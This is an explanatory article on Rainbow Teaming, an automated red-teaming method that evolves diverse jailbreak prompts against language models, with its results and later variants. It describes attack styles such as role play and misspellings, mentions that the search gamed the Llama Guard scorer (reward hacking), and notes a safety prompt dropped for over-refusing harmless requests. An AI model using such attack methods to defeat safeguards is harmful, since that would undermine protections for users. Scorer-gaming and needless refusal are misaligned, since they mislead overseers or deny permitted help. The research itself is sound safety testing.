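# Rainbow Teaming: searching for diverse adversarial prompts with MAP-Elites

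## Background: automated red teaming and the MAP-Elites algorithm

Rainbow Teaming is an automated method for finding many different prompts that make a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, respond unsafely. It stores the prompts in a grid sorted by type of risk and style of attack. Language models write and judge the prompts, improving the grid step by step. Samvelyan, Raparthy and ten colleagues at Meta, University College London and Oxford first posted *Rainbow Teaming* in February 2024. The first version reported attacks on Meta's Llama 2 models, and the final version added Llama 3. They presented the work at NeurIPS 2024, a leading machine-learning conference.

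### Red teaming and the attack success rate

Red teaming means testing a system by trying to make it fail. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) traces the practice to simulations the US military ran in the 1960s to anticipate Soviet threats. To red team a language model, testers write adversarial prompts, which are inputs meant to make the model give an unsafe or wrong response.

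At first, people did much of the red teaming by hand. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) released 38,961 of these manual attacks with *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*. They also found that models trained on human feedback to be helpful and harmless became harder to attack as they grew larger, so human testers have to work harder for each success against the models that companies want to deploy. Testers also have to repeat this work. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) recommends further rounds of red teaming, especially after a structural change to the application.

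The usual score in red teaming is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of prompts that draw an unsafe response. The rate depends on what the person or program judging the responses counts as unsafe. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that researchers often compare rates that are not comparable, because the studies used different judges, started from different harmful requests or counted successes differently. For the same model, a study that samples many responses to each prompt and counts only the worst can report a much higher rate than a study that samples once.

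The ASR also doesn't account for repetition. If a hundred prompts all succeed but use the same trick with a few words changed, the ASR is 100%, even though the developer has learned of only one weakness.

If the successful prompts all use the same trick, developers don't learn about the model's other weaknesses. The prompts are also less useful for training. Developers can pair them with safe replies and train the model further on the pairs, but the model will mostly learn to resist that one trick. Samvelyan and colleagues give both reasons for wanting variety. *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) offers some independent support for the second. In that study, models trained to refuse a varied set of attack prompts resisted attacks from other automated methods better than models trained on those other methods' prompts did.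 The attacks in that test were probably easier to resist because they came from methods that tend to produce narrow sets.

### Two earlier kinds of automation

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) replaced the human attacker with a language model. The attacker writes test questions, the target (the model under attack) answers them, and a classifier marks the offensive answers. The target was a 280-billion-parameter chatbot built on DeepMind's Gopher model. In the simplest version, the attacker was prompted to continue a list of questions to ask someone, and it generated half a million questions. About 3.7% of them (18,444) drew an offensive reply.

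To raise that share, they trained the writer with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to produce more of whatever earns a high reward. The reward rose with the classifier's confidence that the reply was offensive. Without a constraint, such training tends to make a model repeat one high-scoring output, so they added a penalty for drifting away from the writer's original behaviour. Training minimised α × (drift) + (1 − α) × (reinforcement-learning loss), where a smaller α allows more drift.

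With α at 0.3, the questions drew offensive replies more than 40% of the time, but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible" because the model generating them had converged on a single pattern that worked. With α at 0.4, the questions were about as difficult and varied as those written by paid human adversaries, so this collapse was avoidable. But difficulty and variety still had to be traded off by tuning α.

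Lee and colleagues explain that this happens because reinforcement learning generally concentrates a model's probability on the outputs with the highest reward, and finding a second, equally good attack earns no extra reward. Other researchers had tried giving the attack-writing model a bonus for novelty, but Lee and colleagues found that it was still hard to balance novelty with effectiveness. The problem has persisted since Rainbow Teaming. In the comparisons in *Active Attacks* (2025), earlier methods, including one with a novelty bonus, still converged on a single hazard category, while the new method reached six of eleven. In *Stable-GFlowNet*, Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026) still describe finding attacks that are both effective and diverse as challenging.

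*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey et al., 2023) introduced a more directed method, PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement). A person first writes down one objective, the specific harmful content that the attack should obtain. An attacker model writes a prompt, the target responds, and a judge marks the attempt as a success or a failure. After a failure, the attacker receives the prompt, the response and the verdict, and tries again using the full history of attempts. The target receives only the latest prompt. The loop ends at the first success or when the attempts run out.

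Chao and colleagues ran thirty of these conversations in parallel with at most three attempts in each, which limits PAIR to ninety queries per objective. Successes often took fewer than twenty, whereas a method that optimises strings of characters needed about 256,000. PAIR also needs no access to the target's internals. Its success depended heavily on the target, with 88% of objectives achieved against the Vicuna 13B model and 4% against the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

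This design suits someone who wants one specific output from a model, but it is less suited to surveying the model's weaknesses. Someone must write each objective, so human effort grows in proportion to the number of prompts wanted, as Samvelyan and colleagues point out. The loop also stops at the first success, so it does not search for other ways to elicit the same content.

### Quality-diversity search and MAP-Elites

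Researchers in evolutionary computation had already developed quality-diversity search to deal with the same difficulty in other settings. Quality-diversity algorithms return a collection of good solutions that differ from one another, whereas an ordinary optimiser returns a single best one.

The fitness function *f* gives each solution *x* a score, *f*(*x*), which is higher for better solutions. The descriptor function *d* gives the solution's characteristics, *d*(*x*). For each possible set of characteristics *z*, the search looks for the solution with the highest *f*(*x*) among those with *d*(*x*) = *z*. It compares only solutions with the same characteristics, so a strong solution of one kind cannot replace a weaker solution of another.

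MAP-Elites is a simple algorithm of this family. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, illustrate it with robot design. The fitness of a design might be the robot's speed, and its characteristics might be height and weight. The user divides each characteristic into ranges, which produces a grid, the archive. Each cell of the archive has room for one design, so the finished archive shows the fastest tall and heavy robot found, the fastest tall and light one, and so on. The procedure runs as follows:

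1. Seed the archive. Generate some random solutions, find the fitness and the cell of each, and keep the best one wherever several fall into the same cell.
2. Pick an occupied cell at random and copy its solution, *x*.
3. Change the copy at random to get a new solution, *x′*.
4. Score it by computing *f*(*x′*).
5. File it by computing *d*(*x′*), which gives the cell where it belongs.
6. Put it in that cell if the cell is empty or if the present occupant has a lower fitness. Otherwise throw it away.

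Steps 2 to 6 repeat until the time or the computing budget runs out.

The new solution often belongs in a different cell from its parent, which accounts for much of the algorithm's strength. A mediocre solution in one cell may be a small change away from an excellent solution in another, which makes it a stepping stone. Mouret and Clune cite an experiment in which MAP-Elites found better solutions for each cell than a separate search devoted to that cell did.

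Mouret and Clune also warn that some cells may stay empty, either because no solution exists (physics may rule out a robot that is both very tall and very light) or because the search failed to find one. An empty cell looks the same in both cases, so in red teaming, a cell without a successful attack is only weak evidence that the model is safe against that kind of attack.

### A worked example

As an example, MAP-Elites could search for trivia questions that a chatbot gets wrong. The archive has two topics, geography and food, and two lengths, short (up to 35 characters) and long, which makes four cells. A question's fitness is the share of ten tries in which the chatbot answers it wrongly. The fitness values in this example are invented.

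The archive starts with two questions. "What is the capital of Australia?" scores 0.2 and goes into the cell for short geography questions. "Which country does halloumi cheese come from?" scores 0.3 and goes into the cell for long food questions.

In round one, the algorithm picks the question about the capital and changes it to "Which city housed Australia's parliament before Canberra?" (Melbourne). The new question scores 0.5 and goes into the cell for long geography questions because that cell is empty. The original question has a lower score but stays in its own cell.

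In round two, the algorithm starts from the halloumi question and replaces halloumi with feta. The new question scores 0.1 and falls in the same cell as the halloumi question, which scored 0.3, so the algorithm discards the new one.

Round three picks the parliament question and turns it into one about food, "What did growers call kiwifruit before its 1959 renaming?" (Chinese gooseberry). This scores 0.6 and replaces the halloumi question. The archive now looks like this:

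| | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|
| Geography | What is the capital of Australia? (invented fitness 0.2) | Which city housed Australia's parliament before Canberra? (invented fitness 0.5) |
| Food | empty | What did growers call kiwifruit before its 1959 renaming? (invented fitness 0.6) |

The useful idea, asking what came before the familiar answer, arose in a geography question and then worked in a food question. A search that only varied the cheese might never have found it. Any short food question would fill the empty cell for that category, even with a fitness of zero, because later rounds can modify even a poor question.

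### From football to prompts

Before Rainbow Teaming, its first author had used MAP-Elites to look for weaknesses in a football-playing AI. *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (Samvelyan, Paglieri et al., 2024) applied a method called MADRID to TiZero, a team of software players that had trained for 45 days on a simulated football game. Each solution was a starting arrangement of the players and the ball, and the archive divided the pitch into 160 cells by the ball's position. Fitness was an estimate of regret, meaning how much better another team would have done than TiZero from the same arrangement. Most of the comparison teams were earlier versions of TiZero, saved during its training, yet the search found many positions in which they did better, including some where TiZero mishandled the offside rule or scored own goals.

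*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, Samvelyan's doctoral thesis (2025), describes Rainbow Teaming as directly inspired by MADRID. Rainbow Teaming searches over prompts instead of football positions, and it tests a language model instead of a football team. It keeps the basic MAP-Elites loop, but one language model modifies the prompts and another judges whether a new prompt should replace the one in its cell.

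For safety testing, the archive has two dimensions, risk category and attack style. The risk category is the subject of the unsafe response that the prompt tries to elicit. The ten categories include Violence and Hate, Fraud and Scams, Self-Harm, and Cybercrime and Hacking. Six come from Llama Guard, Meta's classifier for labelling prompts and responses as safe or unsafe, and the paper adds four. The attack style is the way the prompt tries to get past the model's training. The ten styles include Slang, Role Play, Misspellings, Technical Terms and Historical Scenario. This gives 100 cells, each of which holds at most one prompt. A cell's descriptor is its pair of labels, such as Fraud and Scams with Misspellings.

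Separating subject from style makes the finished archive easier to interpret. If prompts about one risk succeed in nearly every style, the model handles that subject badly, whereas a style that succeeds across nearly all the risks indicates a problem with how the model reacts to that style. Other uses need other dimensions, so Rainbow Teaming sorted the questions in its trivia experiment by topic, length and interrogative word.

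The grid also limits what the search can find, because people choose the categories beforehand and the search cannot add to them. A weakness that fits none of the labels may go unnoticed. Samvelyan and colleagues acknowledge this, and that the size of the grid caps the number of prompts in an archive, though users can add categories or store several prompts in a cell. The categories also overlap. For example, a prompt about stealing card details online could count as fraud or hacking, and nearly the same text could occupy both cells. A full archive can therefore contain less variety than its hundred labels suggest, so the method also compares each new prompt's wording with its parent's.

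## How the search writes, filters and judges prompts

The archive needs some prompts before the search can start. For the safety experiments, Samvelyan and colleagues had a language model write a first set for the risk categories and then rewrite it in the different attack styles. The method can also start from existing prompts, and their trivia and cybersecurity experiments used public datasets for this.

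The search runs for 2,000 iterations and uses language models in three roles. The mutator rewrites stored prompts, the target responds to prompts, and the judge compares the target's responses. A 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model was both mutator and judge, while the main targets had 7 or 8 billion parameters.

### One iteration

The paper illustrates the loop with a stored prompt labelled "Criminal Planning" and "Role Play", which the search turns into a candidate for the cell labelled "Fraud and Scams" and "Misspellings".

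1. Draw a parent. Every prompt in the archive has the same chance. In this case the draw gives the prompt for Criminal Planning with Role Play.
2. Choose a destination. The search picks a different cell, favouring cells with low fitness. Here it picks Fraud and Scams with Misspellings.
3. Rewrite the parent once per dimension. The mutator first changes the subject from criminal planning to fraud. It then takes that version and misspells it, which gives the candidate.
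4. Check the wording. If the candidate is too similar to its parent, the search discards it and the attempt ends.
5. Query the target. The target receives the candidate, and the search records the response.
6. Update the archive. If the destination is empty, the candidate goes in, however harmless the response. Otherwise the judge compares the new response with the one stored for the cell's present occupant. The candidate takes the cell if its response is more harmful.

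In step 3, the mutator's prompt includes a few examples of the required change. All risk categories share one set, but each attack style has its own handwritten set. Samvelyan and colleagues withheld these examples to prevent misuse, so other researchers have to write their own and cannot repeat the experiments exactly.

In the paper's illustration, the finished candidate has the new style label Misspellings but still asks the target to play a role, as its parent did. Stepping stones are supposed to pass on features in this way, but as a result the label describes only part of what the prompt does.

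Step 6 relies on a single stored response for each prompt. If a target's responses vary between tries, a prompt can take a cell because of one unusually harmful response and then be hard to replace.

### Choosing the cell in advance

MAP-Elites changes a solution and then works out which cell the result belongs in, whereas Rainbow Teaming chooses the cell first and then changes a prompt to fit it. Samvelyan and colleagues give three reasons for this order. It removes the need to sort prompts with a classifier, which could make mistakes. It prevents whole categories from being missed, as might happen if the mutator kept producing the subjects and styles it generates most readily. It also lets the search focus on cells that still lack a good attack.

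Each cell's fitness is Llama Guard's probability that the stored response is unsafe. The search uses fitness only to choose which cell to try next. Unlike in MAP-Elites, fitness does not affect whether a new prompt replaces an old one.

The intended rule makes the chance of choosing cell *z* proportional to e^(−*F*(*z*)/*t*), where *F*(*z*) is the cell's fitness and *t* is the temperature. A lower temperature favors low-fitness cells more strongly. The experiments used a temperature of 0.1, which gives a cell with fitness 0.2 a weight of e^(−2) and a cell with fitness 0.9 a weight of e^(−9). The first cell is therefore about 1,100 times more likely to be chosen.

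The pseudocode in both the NeurIPS paper and Samvelyan's thesis omits the minus sign. As printed, the formula would make the cell with fitness 0.9 the more likely choice by the same factor, and the search would keep returning to cells it had already solved. The omission is very probably a misprint, because the comment beside the formula and the main text both describe a bias towards low fitness.

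With the minus sign, the rule strongly favors cells with low fitness. If 99 cells have a fitness of 0.9 and one has a fitness of 0, the weak cell receives about 99% of the attempts. That is efficient if the cell only needs more tries, but if no prompt can succeed there, the search could waste most of its remaining attempts on it. Once every cell scores between 0.9 and 1, the preference is much weaker, and no cell is more than about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen as another.

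### Discarding near-copies

The filter in step 4 uses BLEU, a measure of word overlap developed to score machine translation. Standard BLEU calculates the proportions of single words, pairs, triples and runs of four words in one text that also appear in another, then combines the four proportions into a score from 0 to 1. For example, "What is the capital of Austria?" scores about 0.64 against "What is the capital of Australia?", counting the question mark as a word. The experiments used a threshold of 0.6, so the filter would discard a rewrite this similar to the original. It discarded about 24% of the mutator's output.

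Samvelyan and colleagues also ran the search without the filter to see what it contributes. The table gives averages over three runs. Self-BLEU measures word overlap among all the prompts in an archive, ROUGE-L measures long shared sequences of words, and BERTScore uses a language model to estimate similarity of meaning. The compression ratio is how much a standard file-compression program can shrink the archive, and repetitive text shrinks more. A lower number on any of the four means a more varied archive.

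| | With filter | Without filter |
|---|---|---|
| ASR, judged by GPT-4 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Self-BLEU | 0.42 | 0.79 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.15 | 0.39 |
| BERTScore | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Compression ratio | 3.10 | 6.35 |

Without the filter, attacks succeeded more often but were much less varied, because the search reused highly effective prompts across many cells. Self-BLEU improved with the filter partly because the filter uses BLEU, but the other three measures also improved.

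The filter compares a candidate only with its parent, so two prompts in different cells can still resemble each other if they descend from the same parent or if several rounds of rewriting bring back earlier wording. It also checks only for matching words, so a rewrite that misspells most of the words will pass even if it makes the same request.

### Comparing responses in pairs

The judge sees two responses, without the prompts that produced them, and picks the more harmful one. Under its instructions, offensive language, encouragement of illegal acts and step-by-step directions for a crime make a response worse, while refusals, explanations of why a request is unethical and suggestions of legitimate alternatives make it better.

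When a language model judges two responses, their order can affect its choice. The search therefore runs the judge four times, twice in each order, and takes the majority verdict. If the judge always chose the first response, each prompt would get two votes, so the bias would cancel out. The candidate must win to replace the stored prompt, so a tie presumably leaves the cell unchanged.

Rainbow Teaming uses a judge model to compare two responses directly, although it would be simpler to compare the Llama Guard scores that the search already calculates. Samvelyan and colleagues gave two reasons. First, earlier research had found that language models agree with people more often when they compare two answers than when they grade one. This matters more in a search, because thousands of attempts to raise a score are likely to turn up prompts that exploit the scorer's mistakes, a problem known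 as reward hacking. Second, scores have a maximum, so once a stored prompt reaches 1.0, no later prompt can beat it, even one that draws a plainly more harmful response.

The researchers tested this by running a version in which a candidate replaced the stored prompt whenever its Llama Guard score was higher. This version had a higher ASR than the standard one when Llama Guard was the evaluator, but a lower one when GPT-4 was, so the search had apparently overfit to Llama Guard. The researchers also thought its prompts looked worse. Its archive updates became rare once scores approached the maximum, whereas the standard version, which uses a judge, kept replacing prompts even after it had filled the archive with successful ones.

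The disagreement between the two evaluators is good evidence against optimising a Llama Guard score. It is weaker evidence for pairwise comparison itself, because the two versions also used different models to decide. A fairer test would have had the same Llama 2 model score responses one at a time. The continuing updates may mean that the prompts kept improving, but a judge that gave inconsistent verdicts would also keep replacing prompts. This experiment used a seed dataset, slightly different instructions for the mutator and two renamed categories, so its figures are not comparable with the paper's other results.

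*RainbowPlus* (2025), a later variant, stores several prompts in each cell. It returns to a numerical fitness function instead of using a judge, and admits prompts that score above a threshold.

### Testing the stepping stones

Two further comparisons, both against the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, tested whether it helps to build on stored prompts. In the first, No Stepping Stones, the mutator wrote each candidate from scratch for the chosen risk category and then applied the attack style. In the second, Same Cell Mutations, the mutator rewrote stored prompts, but each candidate competed only for its parent's cell, so prompts could not spread from one cell to another. The full method reached a higher ASR than either, as judged by GPT-4.

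The first result supports reusing old prompts. The second is harder to interpret because Same Cell Mutations seems to remove both the preference for weak cells and the exchange between cells, and either change could have lowered its ASR. The preference is lost because the search draws parents uniformly, so keeping each candidate in its parent's cell means that target cells are chosen uniformly too.

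The trivia experiment also tested stepping stones. The judge checked whether a question was factual and whether a stronger model answered it better than the target did. Questions that met both conditions entered the archive with a fitness of 1. A question that failed either condition could still enter an empty cell, with a fitness of 0.1.

Samvelyan and colleagues compared this with a version that wrote every question from scratch. The full method filled 97% of the cells, and the from-scratch version filled 90%. The full method also had higher average fitness (0.91 against 0.79) and more varied questions (a self-BLEU of 0.50 against 0.60, where lower means more varied). The cells that the from-scratch version left empty were mainly for short questions, perhaps because shortening an existing question is easier for a language model than writing a very short one that also has the right topic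 and question word.

### Computing cost

Each iteration makes seven calls: two to the mutator, one to the target and four to the judge. A run of 2,000 iterations therefore makes 14,000 calls. Each call handles a batch of prompts, but the paper is inconsistent about the batch size. Its discussion of compute gives 16 for most experiments, while its settings for the safety experiments give 32.

Depending on which is right, a run produces 32,000 or 64,000 candidates for its 100 cells, an average of 320 or 640 per cell. If every candidate went through all seven calls, the models would generate 224,000 or 448,000 texts. The real number should be somewhat lower because the filter removes about a quarter of the candidates before they reach the target. But the count of seven leaves out Llama Guard, which has to score each prompt that enters the archive.

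A run typically took about two days. Samvelyan and colleagues had access to between 128 and 256 Nvidia A100 data-centre chips, but they do not specify how many a single run used. They concede that the method needs far more computing than simpler attacks, and argue that this makes it less attractive to malicious users, who would usually want one particular output anyway. But they expect it to need less computing as models improve. If one call to the judge were reliable enough, an iteration would need four calls instead of seven, and the computing required would deter fewer people.

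To speed up the search, *Ferret* (Pala, Toh and colleagues, 2024) has the mutator produce several candidates per iteration and ranks them with a scoring function. This shortened the time needed to reach a 90% attack success rate by 15.2%.

### Whether the prompts match their labels

The search chooses the cell in advance and relies on the mutator to write a prompt that fits it. A candidate meant for Fraud and Scams with Slang goes into that cell whether or not it contains any slang. The BLEU filter measures only overlap with the parent, and the judge assesses only how harmful the responses are. Llama Guard, when used as an evaluator, partly checks the subject because it counts an attack as successful only if the response violates the cell's own risk category, but nothing in the loop checks the style.

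*Rainbow-Teaming for the Polish Language* (Krasnodębska, Chrabąszcz and Kusa, 2025) provides some evidence on how often this assumption fails. The study did not run the evolutionary search, although its subtitle is "A Reproducibility Study". Its program drew one of 14 risk categories and one of ten attack styles at random. It then drew a specific activity within the category, from a list of 278, and a specific version of the style, from a list of 124. An 11-billion-parameter Polish model called Bielik wrote a prompt to that description, and Llama Guard removed the prompts it classified as safe. This left 18,656 harmful prompts. The program used no archive, parent prompts or judge, so the results are evidence about the labelling and not about the method as a whole.

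One reviewer read 473 of the harmful prompts. About 90% were well formed, but only 43.4% showed the requested style. A second reviewer read 500 harmless prompts that Bielik had written about the same subjects, and found the requested style in 71.7%. Krasnodębska and colleagues think part of this gap may come from the two reviewers applying different standards. Misspellings and uncommon dialects had the lowest success rates. Some combinations also made little sense, such as a historical scenario about abusing a code interpreter. The risk categories were much more reliable than the styles and mostly matched the request.

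The 43.4% figure may not carry over to Rainbow Teaming. Bielik had to handle subject and style in one instruction, whereas Rainbow Teaming applies the style in a separate rewrite, with examples for each style and a much larger model, which should help. But the search could also make the problem worse if the target resists misspelled prompts and the mutator sometimes fails to misspell them. The correctly spelled prompts would then draw the more harmful responses, and the judge would keep them.

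Mislabelled prompts are still successful attacks, so they do not change an ASR that ignores the labels. But they make the archive a less reliable guide to the model's weaknesses. A developer who finds the Slang cells full of successful prompts might train the model to handle slang, even though many of those prompts contain none.

Two later methods check the labels. Pala and colleagues add a filter to remove candidates outside the intended risk category, although the Polish results suggest that style is the bigger problem. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) uses a model to classify each prompt's actual attack style before filing it. This restores the original order of MAP-Elites, but also the risk that the classifier puts a prompt in the wrong cell.

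## How often the attacks succeeded, and what later tests found

A prompt stored in the wrong cell can still draw an unsafe response, and most of the stored prompts in the original experiments drew one. Samvelyan and colleagues ran the search three times against each of four small open models and had GPT-4 classify the responses as safe or unsafe. After 2,000 iterations, the attack success rate (ASR) was about 92% for Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and 98% for Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. Larger models were no safer, with an ASR of at least 90% on the 7B, 13B and 70B versions of Llama 2-chat according to both GPT-4 and Llama Guard.

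These results are from 2024, for models released in 2023 and 2024. The search made several hundred attempts, on average, for each combination of risk and style, and kept one prompt for each. The 92% therefore means that it eventually found a working prompt for about 92 of the 100 combinations. The share of all attempts that worked was probably much lower.

### The effect of a system prompt

The main experiments sent each attack to the target model without a system prompt, the standing instruction that developers usually put before the user's message. Samvelyan and colleagues also tested two system prompts on Llama 2-chat 7B. One only told the model to be helpful. The other, which Meta had originally released with Llama 2, also told it to be safe and to avoid harmful content.

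| System prompt | ASR, judged by GPT-4 | ASR, judged by Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 95% |
| Helpful | 82% | 93% |
| Helpful and safe | 51% | 74% |

The safety prompt, a few sentences of instruction, lowered the attack success rate by more than 40 percentage points, as judged by GPT-4. But Meta had already dropped it because it made the model refuse too many harmless requests.

In the last row, Llama Guard counted more successes than GPT-4, by 23 points. This is surprising because Llama Guard had the narrower criterion. It counted only responses that violated the cell's own risk category, while GPT-4 counted any unsafe response. The search may have contributed to the difference, because it keeps returning to a cell until Llama Guard rates the response there as unsafe.

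### How much depends on the evaluator

To test whether GPT-4 or Llama Guard could reasonably substitute for human judgement, four of the paper's authors labelled 100 responses. The responses came from attacks on the 7B and 70B versions of Llama 2-chat, some with the safety prompt and some without. The labellers did not know the mix or the expected attack success rate. They rated 70% of the responses unsafe on average, compared with 66% for GPT-4 and 77% for Llama Guard.

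Two human labellers agreed with each other on 83% of the responses. GPT-4 agreed with the humans on 81%, and Llama Guard on 78%. Samvelyan and colleagues conclude that both models are good proxies for people. However, two people who each labelled 70% of the responses unsafe at random would agree on 58% of them, which makes the figures less impressive. The check is also small, and the labellers were assessing their own method. Still, it gives no sign that GPT-4 overestimated the ASR, and it suggests that Llama Guard's figures are somewhat high.

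The evaluator mattered far more in a test on JailbreakBench, a public list of 100 specific harmful behaviours. Samvelyan and colleagues kept their ten attack styles but replaced the risk categories with these behaviours, which gave 1,000 prompts. For comparison, they used the same attack-writing model to generate 2,000 prompts with PAIR, which pursues one written objective at a time. They tried each prompt four times and counted it as a success if any response was harmful.

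| | PAIR | Rainbow Teaming |
|---|---|---|
| Successful prompts, JailbreakBench classifier | 1 | 8 |
| Behaviours obtained, JailbreakBench classifier | 1 | 7 |
| Successful prompts, Llama Guard | 14 | 66 |
| Behaviours obtained, Llama Guard | 11 | 41 |
| Self-BLEU (lower is more varied) | 0.74 | 0.51 |

Rainbow Teaming beat PAIR under both classifiers, so its higher ranking seems fairly reliable. (An earlier published run of PAIR, with a different attacker model, had elicited four behaviours according to the JailbreakBench classifier.) The absolute numbers are less reliable, since the same 1,000 prompts produced 8 successes under one classifier and 66 under the other.

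Even the higher count is under 7% of the prompts, far below 92%. In the main experiments, a prompt about fraud could succeed by drawing any unsafe response about fraud, or any unsafe response at all when GPT-4 was the evaluator. The search could therefore drift towards whichever unsafe responses were easiest to draw from the target. On JailbreakBench, the response had to contain specific content. The researchers acknowledge that their open-ended method is poorly suited to obtaining a specific behaviour.

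In the cybersecurity experiment, the search optimised prompts against the same kind of judge that later graded them, and human experts counted fewer successes than that judge did. The archive had ten categories of cyberattack tactic and ten ranges of prompt length. During the search, Llama 2-chat 70B and CodeLlama 34B together decided whether a response was malicious, following the procedure of a benchmark called CyberSecEval. The researchers then graded the finished archives with CyberSecEval, which rated 100% of the prompts successful against all four targets. Human experts put the figure at 94% for Llama 2-chat 7B, 92% for CodeLlama 7B, and 80% for both Llama 2-chat 70B and CodeLlama 34B. The gap was largest for the two models that also did the judging, but this could be a coincidence because the human check covered only one archive per target.

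*AI Finds A Way* (2026) includes a first-hand account of how the team met this problem earlier in the project, when the search filled the archive with prompts that fooled a scoring model but did not work. Because of that experience, the team compared responses in pairs for the safety experiments.

The archive for trivia questions had 400 cells. The judge compared the answers of the target, Llama 2-chat 7B, only with those of the 70B version of the same model, and nobody checked them against an answer key. One successful question asked for the name of the ship in *Moby-Dick*. The larger model answered "Pequod", and the target answered "USS Enterprise". The average fitness of 0.91 therefore reflects where the judge considered the smaller model worse than the larger one. A question that both models get wrong in the same way would not count as a success.

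### Transfer to other models

Samvelyan and colleagues also tried the prompts found for each model on the other models and on GPT-4o, which the search had never attacked. Llama Guard judged the responses, and each prompt again had four tries. The table's rows show the model the search attacked, and its columns show the model that received the finished prompts.

| | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Vicuna 7B | GPT-4o |
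|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 95% | 57% | 64% | 67% | 48% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% | 90% | 82% | 75% | 66% |
| Mistral 7B | 1% | 10% | 96% | 65% | 12% |
| Vicuna 7B | 3% | 16% | 93% | 93% | 41% |

On average, the attack success rate on a new model was about half that on the original model, with results ranging from 1% to 93%. Prompts found against the more resistant Llama models worked fairly well on other models, but those found against Mistral almost never worked on Llama 2, presumably because a prompt can succeed against an easy target without being strong enough to defeat a harder one. A tester who cannot afford to run thousands of queries against a commercial model would do better to search against a resistant open model first.

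The researchers conclude from the 66% ASR on GPT-4o that open and closed models do not differ significantly. One closed model is too little evidence for that, especially since its ASR ranged from 12% to 66% depending on the source of the prompts.

### A much less successful re-run

*RainbowPlus*, the variant that stores several prompts in each cell, scores each prompt by the probability a small Llama Guard model assigns to the response being unsafe, and keeps every prompt that scores above 0.6. Scoring prompts independently takes less computation than pairwise judging, which would have to compare each candidate with every prompt already in the cell.

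The researchers compared the two methods by running each for 1,000 iterations against four newer models, starting from six sets of seed prompts. The table gives the lowest and highest ASR across the six sets.

| Target | Rainbow Teaming | RainbowPlus, all prompts | RainbowPlus, best prompt per cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 54–64% | 87–89% | 96–97% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36–47% | 70–76% | 82–90% |
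| Qwen2.5 7B | 29–32% | 79–87% | 90–94% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3–14% | 40–87% | 66–91% |

The lowest success rates are far below the original 92%. Rainbow Teaming reached 54.36% on Ministral with one set of seeds and 2.84% on Gemma 2 with another.

But this experiment differed from the original in nearly every respect. The mutator had 3 billion parameters and the judge had 1 billion, whereas the original used a 70-billion-parameter model for both. The judge was a Llama Guard model, which Meta trained to label one conversation as safe or unsafe, so it may be bad at deciding which of two responses is worse. The targets and seeds were also different, and the researchers had to write their own instructions for the mutator because the originals are secret. Even if Rainbow Teaming had the same 20 rewrites per iteration as RainbowPlus, it would have produced only 20,000 candidates, compared with at least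 32,000 in the original runs.

The weak mutator cannot fully explain the low ASR, because RainbowPlus used the same mutator and seeds and reached 83% on Gemma 2, compared with 2.84% for Rainbow Teaming. The judge is a more likely cause. The re-run does not refute the original results, since it attacked none of the original targets, but it suggests that the high ASRs depended on large helper models and careful instructions as well as on the algorithm.

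RainbowPlus's abstract reports 10,418 unique prompts and an ASR of 95.55% on Ministral, but no single version achieved both. The 95.55% comes from a version that keeps only the highest-scoring prompt in each cell, while the full collection had an ASR of about 87%. The grader was an 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard model, closely related to the one whose score the search was raising. If the two models make similar mistakes, some of the prompts counted as successes will have exploited those mistakes, as happened when the original team optimised a Llama Guard score. A check by people or by an unrelated model would help settle this.

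A second test used HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, and 12 target models. Each request counted as at most one success, however many prompts the method derived from it. RainbowPlus averaged 81.1%, and AutoDAN-Turbo, the strongest rival, averaged 77.2%. Nearly all of that lead comes from one model, Llama 2 7B, where RainbowPlus scored 79.0% and AutoDAN-Turbo 36.3%. Most of the rivals' results came from earlier papers, not from side-by-side runs. RainbowPlus did much worse on the two commercial models, scoring 29% on GPT-4o mini and 6% on GPT-4.1 Nano.

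### Changing the attacker, the solutions or the grid

Other researchers kept the idea of a varied collection but replaced larger parts of the method. Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming, by Wang and colleagues, trains attackers instead of evolving individual prompts. It starts with four copies of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and trains each to specialise in some of the attack styles. An attacker's reward is the product of three probabilities: that the response is unsafe, that it falls in the requested risk category, and that the prompt shows the requested style. An effective prompt in the wrong style therefore gets a low reward, which addresses the labelling problem.

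Their grid has 14 risk categories and 11 styles, or 154 cells, and classifiers assign each prompt to a cell. The trained attackers filled 96–98% of the grid, while Rainbow Teaming filled 40% on Llama 3.1 8B, 66% on Gemma 2 9B and 46% on Qwen2.5 7B. Rainbow Teaming puts a prompt in any empty cell it tries, going by the prompt's intended label. When classifiers sort the prompts by content instead, many evidently land in cells that are already full, which lowers the coverage. This fits the Polish finding that prompts often lack the requested style.

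The comparison was not quite even, because Rainbow Teaming started from raw benchmark prompts, while the trained attackers first learned from prompts that PAIR had improved. The attackers can also generate as many prompts as needed to fill a cell. When a different model relabeled the styles, the attackers' total score fell by 2–10% but stayed ahead of two other ways of training attackers. This check did not include Rainbow Teaming. The prompts that the trained attackers found against Gemma 2 9B also transferred to GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-Chat better than the other methods' prompts did.

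In *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety*, Mitra (2026) evolves attack strategies instead of wording. Each strategy combines a way of framing the request, a way of encoding the text and a persona, and a program assembles the prompt from templates. The archive sorts strategies by framing, encoding and length, so a developer can see which combination worked without interpreting the prompt.

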